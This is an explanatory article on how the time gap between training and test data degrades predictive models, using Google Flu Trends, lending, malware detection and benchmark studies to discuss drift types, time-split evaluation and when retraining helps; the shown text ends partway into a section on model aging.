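# How the time gap between training and test data degrades predictive models, and when retraining on newer data helps

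## What a temporal gap is and how data change over time

A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will default, from things already on record, such as the borrower's income. Its developers fit it to past cases in which they know both. By the time other people use it on new cases, prices have risen, habits have changed, and institutions have rewritten their forms, so the model often performs worse. Researchers call this mismatch between past and new cases temporal distribution shift, or concept drift in the older literature. The standard remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again with newer data.

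The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Google launched it in November 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share from physicians' reports, but one to two weeks late; Google's estimate took about a day. Engineers picked the 45 queries, out of the 50 million most common, that best tracked the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and built a linear model on them (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

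Google Flu Trends worked well for some years. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, reports an average error of 0.30 percentage points from launch to the 2012–13 season. But for the week starting 13 January 2013, the estimate was 10.56 percent and the CDC's figure was 4.52 percent.

The Google Flu Trends model that overestimated flu in 2013 was not the 2008 original, although *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as such. Google had replaced the original in September 2009, after it underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that 48 percent of the original model's search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and that people searched for these less during the pandemic than the earlier pattern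 implied.

Researchers still disagree about why the replacement erred. Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues doubted this in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, because the estimates had exceeded the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, well before the coverage peaked. They suspected changes to Google's search engine. Google never published the list of queries, so outsiders could not settle the dispute. Google ended the service in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that its bad reputation is probably undeserved, since the most cited criticism followed one anomalous season.

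### The gap and the two scores

A snapshot is a set of data collected during a stated period or up to its end. A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest data in its training set. The temporal gap is the time between that cutoff and the date of the data the model is tested or used on. A model with a large gap is stale. The query selection for the first Flu Trends model ended in March 2007, so the model had a gap of 20 months at launch. Its replacement had a cutoff of September 2009, so its gap was 40 months by January 2013.

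Some gap is unavoidable. In consumer lending, a lender typically has to wait at least a year to see which loans default (Gayler, 2006, *Comment*). Collecting enough applications, fitting the model and installing it take more time, so the oldest training data are commonly three years old when the model goes live. The model may then stay in use for another three years.

The in-period score is a model's performance on data from the training period that the developers held out of fitting. The future score is its performance on data from after the cutoff. Olson and colleagues give something close to this comparison for Flu Trends, using R², the share of the week-to-week variation in the official figures that the estimates account for. Nationally, the original model's R² fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 afterwards, and the replacement's fell from 0.94 to 0.73. For New York, the original's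 R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03, while the replacement's rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The earlier number in each pair measures fit to the training weeks, not performance on held-out data. But Cook and colleagues report that Google's engineers held out one flu season while building the original model, and that the correlation in that season was about as good as in the seasons they fitted.

It looked fine because a held-out test answers a narrower question than people usually put to it. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on input x, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, the penalty when the true outcome is y. Averaging the loss over randomly held-out past cases estimates the expected loss under the past distribution, P_past. The user will experience the expected loss under P_future. The difference is

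future loss − in-period loss = Σ [P_future(x, y) − P_past(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all combinations of input and outcome. If the future has the same distribution as the past, the right-hand side is zero and the held-out test does its job. It can also be zero, or negative, when the cases that become more common are no harder than the ones that become rarer, so not every change costs something. What never helps is a larger held-out sample, which only pins down the in-period loss more exactly.

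*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) quotes the credit-scoring specialist Hoadley's remark that a test sample is "usually a random sample of the current population", although it is supposed to represent the future one. Hand illustrated this with 92,258 unsecured personal loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fixed a classification rule at the start of the period and tracked its error rate, which rose. The rule's coefficients stayed the same, so the customers must have changed.

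Yao and colleagues assembled a benchmark of five timestamped datasets, including school portraits, hospital records and news headlines, and found that performance dropped by an average of 20 percent between data from the training period and future data. Because they chose datasets in which performance fell substantially, this figure shows how large the loss can be in real data but is weak evidence of how large it typically is.

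### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y can be factored in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y).

Here P(X) describes which cases turn up, P(Y) how common each outcome is, P(Y|X) the chance of an outcome given the input, and P(X|Y) what the cases with a given outcome look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts changes in the data by which of these factors moves and which stays put. A lender's default model can illustrate all of them. Suppose that in the training years a quarter of applicants were under 30, that 12 percent of them defaulted, and that 6 percent of older applicants did. Overall, 7.5 percent of loans went bad. (These figures are invented.)

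Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the share of loan applicants under 30 might grow from a quarter to half while their default risk stays at 12 percent and everyone else's stays at 6. The overall default rate rises to 9 percent, but a model that predicts 12 and 6 percent for the two groups still gives every applicant the right risk. The shift does harm when it adds applicants for whom the model was already wrong. If the model had seen few young borrowers and put their risk at 9 percent, that three-point error would now affect half of applicants instead of a quarter. Gayler similarly argues that drift in the applicant population would not matter if a lending model were the true one, but that nobody can count on this.

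Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcomes. In the strict version P(X|Y) stays the same, so that defaulters look like the defaulters of earlier years and there are simply more of them. Let a downturn double the default rate to 15 percent. By Bayes' rule the odds of default for every applicant are then multiplied by one common factor:

[0.15 / 0.85] ÷ [0.075 / 0.925] ≈ 2.18.

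The true risk of an applicant under 30 rises from 12 to about 23 percent, and an older applicant's from 6 to about 12. The stale model's probabilities are now roughly half what they should be, but it ranks applicants as well as before. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns about a closely related problem, in which a model can keep applicants in nearly the same order while the default risk at each score changes. A lender who monitors only the ranking then keeps pricing loans on outdated risk estimates. Similarly, in its worst season, 2012–13, Flu Trends followed the rise and fall of the epidemic closely, with a national R² of 0.90, but estimated the season's excess illness at 2.68 times the official figure.

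Concept shift (most papers call it concept drift) is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input should now get a different prediction. In the lending case, applicants who declared an income of 30,000 a year used to default 8 percent of the time. After several years of inflation, 30,000 covers less of the rent and 12 percent of applicants with that income default, although just as many declare it as before. The model still predicts 8 percent. Applicants on 60,000 may be no riskier than before, in which case no single correction factor would fix all the scores. The applications alone don't reveal the change, so the lender has to see who defaults. Flu Trends also fits this description, since a given volume of flu searches went with more illness than before in the spring of 2009 and with less in January 2013.

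These categories overlap. In the downturn example, P(Y|X) also rose, from 12 to 23 percent for the young, so even a strict label shift changes the relation that the model was fitted to. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, therefore did not separate "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, in the inputs, arguing that the difference is not essential in practice. The difference does matter for diagnosis, because it affects what a lender can detect before the outcomes arrive. In practice, the shifts also tend to occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens*. A recession would bring the lender different applicants, more defaults and a new meaning for "self-employed" in the same year.

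### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Data also change at different speeds. Žliobaitė illustrates sudden drift with a newspaper reader whose interest in New Zealand meat prices appears overnight when an editor assigns her an article on them. In gradual drift, the same reader starts thinking about buying a flat, and property news takes up a growing part of her reading over months, alongside her old interests for a time. Early in gradual drift, the few cases of the new kind are easy to mistake for noise. Žliobaitė uses "incremental drift" for a long series of small steps with no overlap between old and new, such as inflation slowly reducing the value of an income of 30,000.

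*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines recurring change as a concept that reappears after some interval. For a lender, the obvious candidate is a recession. Regular seasons do not count, because a model can learn them. If defaults rise every January, the developer can add the month as an input. Žliobaitė does count a season whose timing is uncertain, like the summer peak in ice cream sales, which starts on a different date each year depending on the weather.

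The speed of change affects which old data are worth keeping. After a sudden break, Žliobaitė prefers to train on a window of the latest data. With gradual or recurring change, selecting relevant cases from the whole record tends to work better, since some old cases still apply or will apply again. Whether a change counts as sudden or gradual depends on the length of the record, so a two-year changeover that is gradual in three years of data is sudden in thirty.

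### Changes in the record

A model's input is the recorded data about a borrower or patient, and those data can change even when the person does not. If a hospital renames the field for smoking status, software that reads the old field finds only blanks. If the hospital drops the field, patients with a smoking history look the same in the data as patients without one. Revised coding rules or a new record system can cause such changes in thousands of fields at once.

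Gayler describes this as routine in lending. Lenders build their systems to process loans, with data quality for modelling an afterthought, and change them whenever operations require it, so the data change abruptly even when the applicants are similar. Changes in definitions can affect recorded outcomes too. If a lender starts counting borrowers as in default after four missed months instead of three, its recorded default rate falls even if borrowers behave the same.

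A change in how data are recorded can look like any of the shifts above. Blank fields alter P(X), a new definition of default alters P(Y), and a code whose meaning changes without notice alters P(Y|X). These changes are usually sudden, and someone in the organisation generally knows when they happened. If Lazer and colleagues are right about Flu Trends, it is partly an example, because Google kept modifying the search engine that produced the model's inputs.

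### What newer data did for Flu Trends

To test whether retraining would reduce the error, Copeland and colleagues also refitted the 2009 model to data from 2003 to 2012, then compared both versions with the CDC's figures for the weeks when the error was largest.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Model in use | Same model, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
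| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

The December weeks may lie inside the refitted model's own training period, so the January rows are the fairer test. In January, three more years of training data cut the average error by about two-fifths, from 5.7 points to 3.4, but the estimates were still far too high. Copeland and colleagues concluded that annual updates should help but that more data alone would not settle how to handle truly anomalous years. Google then also changed the method, damping spikes in searches that coincided with news coverage and switching to a different form of regression. Lazer and colleagues calculated that the errors shrank, but that the estimate for the next season's peak was still about 30 percent too high.

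For any model in use, we can ask how much its temporal gap degrades its performance and how much of that loss retraining on newer data would recover.

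## How to measure the loss that time causes

Developers usually split cases at random into training and test sets. If the cases span several years, both sets contain cases from every year, so the model learns from cases dated later than some of those it is tested on. With a time split, developers pick a date, train only on cases from before it and test only on cases from after it.

Random splits usually give the higher score. On records from children's intensive care, for example, *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.847 for a logistic regression on randomly chosen patients and 0.780 on the most recent fifth. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

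How much higher a random split scores depends on the days used. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) tested three models that predict clicks on adverts, using 40 million adverts shown over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained the models on 21–25 October, tested them on 26 October, and compared the results with a random split of all ten days. The random split's AUC was about 0.014 higher for every model. When Liu moved the training window forward by one day, the AUCs differed by less than 0.001 on the nearest test day, with neither method consistently ahead. Two and three days further out, the random split was again higher, by 0.009 to 0.019. Some of the original difference may come from the amount of data, since the random split had 20 percent more training rows than the first window but only 1 percent more than the second.

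A time split also needs a date for every case, and many cases have more than one. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) sorts a dataset of finished trials by completion date. Sorting by start date would have filled the test set with short trials, because the long ones that began in the same months were still running.

Malware datasets have a similar problem. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a collection of Android apps from 2014–2018 twice, once from the apps an archive held in 2019 and once from everything it held in 2025, dating each app by the creation date inside its file. The two versions had different mixes of malware families in 2017 and 2018, because old malware turns up again years later with its old date. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app appeared in the market instead,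 since that is when a detector would have to deal with it.

### The score matrix

A single time split produces only one model, with one training cutoff. Holzinger and Colletti instead divide the timeline into periods, train a model on all data up to the end of each period, and score every model on every period. They hold back 30 percent of each period's cases from training, so no model is scored on cases it was trained on.

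The result is a score matrix, M(i, j), where i is the training cutoff and j is the test period. Here is a small one with invented figures:

| Trained through | Score on 2022 | Score on 2023 | Score on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 86 | 82 |
| 2023 | 90 | 88 | 84 |
| 2024 | 89 | 88 | 85 |

The in-period scores, on the diagonal M(i, i), are 90, 88 and 85. The future cells, to the right of the diagonal (j > i), are 86, 82 and 84. The cells to the left are scores on earlier periods, and would drop if a model did worse on old cases as newer data came in.

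Holzinger and Colletti boil the matrix down to three numbers:

- in-distribution score = average of M(i, i) over all cutoffs i
- future score = average of M(i, j) over all cells with j > i
- decay = in-distribution score − future score

(For error measures, where lower is better, they flip the sign of the decay.) In the invented matrix these are 87.7, 84.0 and 3.7.

Decay alone can mislead, because a model with a smaller decay can still be less accurate across the time gap. Holzinger and Colletti tested networks on a century of American school portraits, where the task was to tell whether the student was male or female. Their largest convolutional network fell from about 93 percent accuracy to 79, a decay of 13.7 points. Their smallest plain network, which ignores the layout of the image, fell from 69 percent to about 62, a decay of only 7.1 points. Someone who chose the network with the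 smaller decay would get about 17 more portraits wrong in every hundred.

The averages also give more weight to old cutoffs. In a matrix with ten periods, the first row supplies nine of the 45 future cells and the ninth row supplies one. The early models have the least training data and the longest gaps, so they lower the future score. On Amazon reviews, Holzinger and Colletti's recurrent networks (which read text word by word) had a decay of up to 0.128 in squared error over the whole matrix, but 0.242 for the earliest cutoffs. It therefore helps to look at rows separately, or to average cells with the same gap, which gives a curve of performance against model age.

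Many studies fill in only one row. The main results of Yao and colleagues use one fixed cutoff per dataset (1970 for the portraits) and report the average and worst scores over all later periods. Scores fell from their in-period level by amounts ranging from 4 points on satellite images to 18.5 on portraits. Yao and colleagues also ran a streaming version, which tests the model from each cutoff on only the next few periods and then averages over the cutoffs. This is closer to the practice of a company that updates its model regularly, but it requires one training run per cutoff.

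### Harder years and older models

In the invented matrix, the model trained through 2022 scores 90 on 2022 and 82 on 2024, a drop of 8 points. Only 3 of those points have to do with the model's age, because the model trained through 2024 scores 85 on 2024. The other 5 would be missing even from an up-to-date model, perhaps because the 2024 cases are noisier or the two classes have become harder to tell apart.

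In general, the fall in a model's score splits into two parts:

M(i, i) − M(i, j) = [M(i, i) − M(j, j)] + [M(j, j) − M(i, j)].

The first bracket compares two up-to-date models, each on its own period, and measures how much harder period j is. The second compares two models on the same period. It is a case of the retraining gain, M(k, j) − M(i, j), which is the score of a model with a later cutoff k minus the score of the older model. The two parts can also have opposite signs. If 2024 had been an easy year, the old model might have scored 91 and the new one 95, and a developer who watched only the old model's score would have seen an improvement.

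A real retraining would recover less than the 3 points. The model trained through 2024 learned from cases in the same year as its test, which is impossible when predicting a future year. The best model available on 1 January 2024 was trained through 2023 and scores 84, so its retraining gain is 2 points. A lender that must wait a year to see who defaults would not have its 2023 outcomes by then, so its gain in this example would be zero.

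The retraining gain can be negative. Liu trained two logistic regressions on windows one day apart and tested both on 28 and 29 October. The model with the later window had a higher calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual click rates, on both days, although it had more training data. Its error was 0.0099 against 0.0082 on the 28th and 0.0073 against 0.0057 on the 29th. These differences were about ten times larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

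The split into two parts is also imperfect if each model trains on everything up to its cutoff, because the later model then has more data as well as newer data, and the retraining gain includes the effects of both. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) avoided this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* by giving every model the same amount of text. They trained small language models on one year of web text each, then compared an older model with the one from the test year.

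Yao and colleagues attribute the drops in their benchmark to changes in the data rather than to harder years, and they trained additional models on both periods to check. Their portrait results show why scores from models trained on only one period are hard to interpret. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86, although the gap was ten years longer. Either the 1980s portraits were harder to classify or the 1990s portraits looked more like the old ones. Finding out which requires scores from models trained on those decades.

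### Comparing a model with an up-to-date one

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, use ratios instead of differences. Their basic quantity, the temporal transfer ratio, is the old model's accuracy on a period divided by the accuracy of a model trained on that period, which they call the oracle. In the invented example this is 82/85, or about 0.96. If the old model beats the oracle, they set the ratio to 1. From this they build two of their three metrics:

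- The temporal adaptation score divides a model's average accuracy over the next several periods by the oracles' average accuracy on the same periods.
- The stability horizon is the largest number of periods ahead at which the ratio is still above a chosen threshold.

The third metric, the drift horizon, is the number of periods until the changes in a model's accuracy since training add up to more than a set amount.

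On the portraits, the method Iovine and colleagues examined most closely had an in-period accuracy of about 99 percent and a future accuracy of about 77 percent around 1970. Its adaptation score was about 90 percent. If the figures cover the same years, the oracles scored about 86 percent, so roughly 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age. Across all the methods they tried, the average adaptation score on portraits was between 96 and 98 percent.

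The methods differed more on satellite images, where the task is to recognise how people use a piece of land. The method with the best in-period accuracy, 32.8 percent, had an adaptation score of 63 percent and a stability horizon of 2.9 years. Continuing to train one model on each new year of data gave almost the same in-period accuracy, 32.5 percent, but an adaptation score of 76 percent and a horizon of 5.1 years.

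One reason to read these numbers cautiously is that the oracle, a model trained on the test year's own data, may be weak. With standard training, Iovine and colleagues fit a new model to each year's satellite images alone, and its in-period accuracy averaged 32 percent. Yao and colleagues reached 58 percent with standard training on fourteen years of the same collection. Training the oracle on too few images lowers its score, which makes the year look harder than it is, and dividing by that low score understates how much an old model has degraded.

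The horizons depend a lot on the settings. The threshold for the stability horizon on satellite images was 0.6, so a model still counted as stable after losing well over a third of the oracle's accuracy. The drift horizon doesn't use the oracle. It adds up changes in the model's raw accuracy in either direction, so a harder or easier year can push a model over the threshold. Iovine and colleagues interpret the drift horizons of about six years as a common limit beyond which adaptation fails. But they could look only six years ahead, and they entered a 7 whenever a model did not cross the threshold in that time. Eight of the ten values for the continually trained model were 7s, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the record.

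### Temporal luck

The result of comparing two classifiers can depend on which year researchers happen to choose as the cutoff, even when both classifiers get the same training data and the same later test data. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. The training period may be unusually informative, or the data may have changed unusually little in the test period.

They trained each of five malware detectors on one year of apps and tested it on the next, for each pair of consecutive years from 2014 to 2018. The table gives the results for four of the detectors on one of the two datasets. Each score is the area under the curve of F1 over the test year. F1 is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

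| Detector | 2014, tested on 2015 | 2015, tested on 2016 | 2016, tested on 2017 | 2017, tested on 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

MalScan was the best detector on 2018 data but the worst on 2015 and 2016 data, so a test on 2018 alone would not have shown its weakness in the earlier years. The fifth detector, HCC, had the same mean and standard deviation as Drebin. On the other dataset, scores varied less from year to year, and HCC stayed between 0.89 and 0.93.

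To address this, Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the windows, as in the last two columns, and also showing the yearly scores when two detectors come out close. For example, the means of Drebin and DeepDrebin differ by 0.02, much less than either detector's score varies from year to year, but Drebin was ahead in three of the four years. I doubt four windows are enough to tell which is better.

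The score from a single split can also be unrepresentative. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares several ways of testing programs that detect attacks on power grids. Training on the first three-quarters of the data and testing on the last quarter gave an F1 score of 0.80. Eight rolling splits gave an average of 0.88, ranging from 0.77 to 0.97, and scores tended to be lower for later cutoffs. The model that made the most use of the order of events scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but also dropped the most under the rolling test, by 0.12.

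Rolling splits are also the only way to separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of the date. With a single cutoff, a gap of three days always falls on the same calendar day, so either could cause a bad score on that day. Liu expected calibration error to grow steadily with the gap, and it did not for any of the three models. But Liu's two cutoffs were only one day apart and shared most of their test days, and Liu notes that this design cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of the date or the day of the week.

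### The validation set has a gap of its own

Most developers hold out a second set of data, the validation set, to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. It must come from before the cutoff, because the test data can't be used for these decisions. A natural choice is the most recent part of the training data, because it looks most like the future. TabReD, a benchmark of timestamped tables from uses such as insurance and food delivery, follows this practice.

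Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test sets and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation. When they divided it at random, scores improved by an average of 2.17 percent across eleven methods. Methods that predict by looking up similar training cases, which had fallen behind decision trees with the original division, also moved up in the ranking.

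Even when the test data comes strictly after everything else, the split between training and validation data affects the real training cutoff. If the newest months go to validation, the model never learns from them, and its gap to the test period is longer than the dataset's end date suggests. Cai and Ye measured this effect on three methods by keeping the validation and test sets fixed and moving the training data closer to the test period, which improved scores by 1.62 percent on average.

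The choice of validation set has a smaller effect. If the validation data directly follows the training data but the test period is further off, developers pick settings that work for a short gap and then use the model over a long one. When Cai and Ye made the two gaps more similar, with the same training data, scores improved by 0.59 percent.

Random validation made results vary much more from run to run. The standard deviation was on average 154 percent higher than with the original division, although the increase ranged from almost nothing for one method to more than 600 percent for another. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the newest data, right up to the cutoff, and validating on the oldest, with a time gap between the two similar to the gap between training and test data. This split improved results as much as random validation did (2.18 percent) and raised the standard deviation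 by only 17 percent.

Validating on data older than the training data works only if the data change about as much going back in time as going forward. Cai and Ye found that it lowered performance by 0.91 percent compared with validating on later data, which was less than the gain from training on fresher data. But Thomas and colleagues found that language models' performance falls faster going forward in time than going back, in which case a validation set from the past would be too easy.

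Another way around the problem is to choose the settings with a validation set and then retrain on all the data, as Yao and colleagues did. There is no agreed procedure. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) also notes this lack, and repeats its comparisons with random validation to see how the methods do under both kinds of validation. A difference of 2 percent between published results on such data may come from the choice of validation set alone, so anyone comparing them should check where that set came from.

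### Forecasting next year's score

Choosing between trained language models raises a related problem, because test questions have dates too. Benchmarks commonly average scores over questions from many years. Thomas and colleagues tested whether that average predicts how well a model will do on next year's questions.

They scored 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including patent classification, biomedical questions, legal citations and reports of software vulnerabilities. Six of the 19 are versions of other models on the list and reason at length before answering. For each model and dataset, they computed a score for every year, then tried to predict each year's score from the earlier ones. The simplest method was to average all earlier years, which represents the usual practice. Another was to repeat the latest year's score. They also tried standard forecasting formulas and Chronos-2,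 a model trained to forecast time series of all kinds. The table shows the average error on a 100-point scale for yearly and monthly predictions.

| Prediction | Error, next year | Error, next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest year alone cut the error by 35 percent, or about one point. Averaging more data normally gives a steadier estimate, but here the older scores were far enough off to outweigh that benefit.

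One point can still matter if two models are close. Thomas and colleagues used the predictions to pick a model from a shortlist, and counted how often the pick was more than two points worse than the best one. For yearly predictions, the methods that took time into account roughly halved the number of these poor choices. The worst case was a task of sorting research papers by subject. Based on the average of all earlier years, Llama-3.1-70B was the pick in each of 11 years, although a version of Qwen3-32B did best in 10 of them. Llama's lead in the oldest years kept its average ahead long after Qwen had overtaken it.

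The effect was larger for coding. Thomas and colleagues used the published results of 28 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new programming problems. The problems were released between May 2023 and April 2025. Using the latest month's score as the prediction gave an error of 8.5 points, 45 percent lower than the 15.5 points from using the average of all earlier months. Predictions from 12-month-old scores had more than twice the error of predictions from one-month-old scores.

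Models may have trained on the older problems, which would make their early scores too high. Thomas and colleagues repeated the test using only problems released after each model's training cutoff, both to make the predictions and to compute the scores being predicted. Using the latest month still cut the error by 39 percent. Leaked problems may account for some of the advantage, but not for most of it.

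These results concern the age of a score, not the age of a model. For example, two of Google's Gemma 3 models were tested on spotting fake Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019. All the posts were older than the models' August 2024 cutoff, so neither model was out of date. Scores from recent years still predicted the next year's score better than scores from earlier years, because the posts themselves had changed.

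In the monthly results, repeating the latest month's score gave a lower error than averaging all earlier months, but led to worse choices of model. Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each prediction error into a part that all 19 models share and a part specific to each model. If one month's questions are hard for every model, all the scores drop together and the ranking stays the same. Most of the latest month's advantage over the long-run average came from the shared part. Without it, that advantage fell from 20 percent to 3 percent, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23 percent and did choose better models.

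## Why some learned patterns last and others expire

Training a model means searching for the rule with the smallest error on the training data. Any pattern that reduces this error can become part of the rule, and the training data can't show whether the pattern will hold after the training period. Most models rely on some patterns that hold for decades and on others that depend on conditions in the training years and later weaken, vanish or reverse.

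Take a lender in the 1990s who records each applicant's existing debts and whether the applicant has a landline at home. Heavy debts make repayment less likely in any decade. A landline makes it more likely, because people who have one tend to have a settled address, but this stops being true once mobile phones spread and reliable borrowers give up their landlines. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

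Let y be how much of the loan a borrower repays, x₁ the debts and x₂ the landline. To keep things simple, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in every period. In period t,

y = a · x₁ + b_t · x₂ + noise,

where a stays the same and b_t changes. A model that predicts a · x₁ + w · x₂ then has an expected squared error of

variance of the noise + (w − b_t)².

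With plenty of data from period 0, the model learns w = b₀ and the second term disappears. For b₀ = 0.6, the table compares this model with one that ignores the landline (w = 0).

| True weight of the landline, b_t | Extra error with w = 0.6 | Extra error with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (training years) | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

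The model that uses the landline scores better on in-period data, but on future data it does worse than the model without it once b_t has fallen below half of its original value, b₀. More applications from the same years would only make the estimate of b₀ more precise. The best fixed weight for the landline is the average of b_t over the time the model is in use, and this average moves further from b₀ the longer b_t keeps falling.

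Real models contain thousands or millions of weights. A more flexible model can pick up more of the weak regularities in its training years, which raises its score on data from those years. The effect on its future score depends on how many of those regularities keep enough of their strength.

### Do the best-fitting models lose the most?

Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 networks on their portrait task, with pictures from 1905 to 2013. They trained twelve of them from scratch, using four designs in three sizes each:

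- Plain networks treat an image as a list of pixels.
- Convolutional networks look for small shapes, such as an edge, anywhere in the image.
- Residual networks are convolutional networks with extra connections that make deep versions easier to train.
- Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compare the patches with one another.

The other nine were encoders that other researchers had pretrained on large general image collections. Holzinger and Colletti froze these and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

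The table shows six of the 21, with accuracy averaged over all training cutoffs. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so the last column divides the decay by the number of points by which in-period accuracy exceeds 50 percent.

| Network | In-period accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest convolutional | 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
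| Largest residual | 90% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Medium plain | 86% | 73.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt (frozen encoder) | 80% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Smallest plain | 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3 (frozen encoder) | 66% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The networks with the best in-period accuracy lost the most points, and the nine frozen encoders mostly fell in between, losing 7.9 to 10.4. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that best separate male from female portraits in one period are also the most specific to it, so they stop working first as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the predictions. In a convolutional network trained through 1950, these pixels were spread over the cheeks and mouth. With training through 1970 they were concentrated around the eyes, while in a plain network they covered the whole picture, including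 the background. Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive, and they did not test whether the eyes in particular changed in later portraits.

Judging by the last column, I doubt that the patterns in the better networks expire faster. All the networks fall close to chance accuracy as the gap grows, so one that starts at 93 percent has more accuracy to lose. Relative to chance, the largest convolutional network lost slightly less than the smallest plain one. It also had the highest average accuracy on future years, although its lead disappears at the longest gaps.

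Holzinger and Colletti caution that they did not match the networks in size, so the effects of size and design are partly confounded. The largest convolutional network has 2.1 million adjustable weights and the smallest plain one has 98,000. The smallest convolutional network is close to that, with 94,000 weights. It reached 87 percent in-period and lost 12.3 points, so design matters even at similar size. Size also matters, since the plain design rose from 69 to 86 percent with about four times as many weights, and its decay rose from 7.1 to 12.7 points. In both comparisons the change that improved the fit also increased the decay.

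The averages also combine very different cutoffs, and the frozen encoders, though steady on average, were not steady at every one. When trained through 1944, they lost 21.4 points, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks, and were only 67 percent accurate on later years, compared with 80 percent. When trained through 1978, every design did better on later years than on 1978 itself, probably because that year's portraits were hard to classify.

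In the second task, networks had to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. Performance was measured by squared error, with each star rating weighted equally. Networks that use word order fitted the training period best. The smallest recurrent network, for instance, had an error of 0.68 in-period and 0.80 on future reviews, compared with 0.77 and 0.84 for a network that averages the words. Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking reverses far enough into the future, and it did among networks trained only on the first half of 2014. On later reviews, the recurrent networks had an average error of 1.10 and the word-averaging ones 0.99. With three more years of training data, the recurrent networks were ahead again, at 0.79 against 0.82.

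The third task, sorting papers from the preprint server arXiv into seven subjects by title and abstract, showed no trade-off. The four designs that Holzinger and Colletti trained had almost the same in-period AUC, 97.2 to 98.1 percent, and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. All four used word representations from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Holzinger and Colletti argue that these representations already encode a paper's topic, so no design could gain an advantage that it might later lose.

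Using RoBERTa also makes the time gaps on the two text tasks shorter than they look. It learned from text collected up to 2019, so a classifier built on it with a nominal cutoff of 2000 already encodes some vocabulary from the next two decades. The frozen image encoders have the same problem, since their training pictures date from long after most of the portrait cutoffs.

### Why the same data can age one model and spare another

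In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues studied AI aging, their term for the growth of a model's error with the time since its training. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's price of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tried ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

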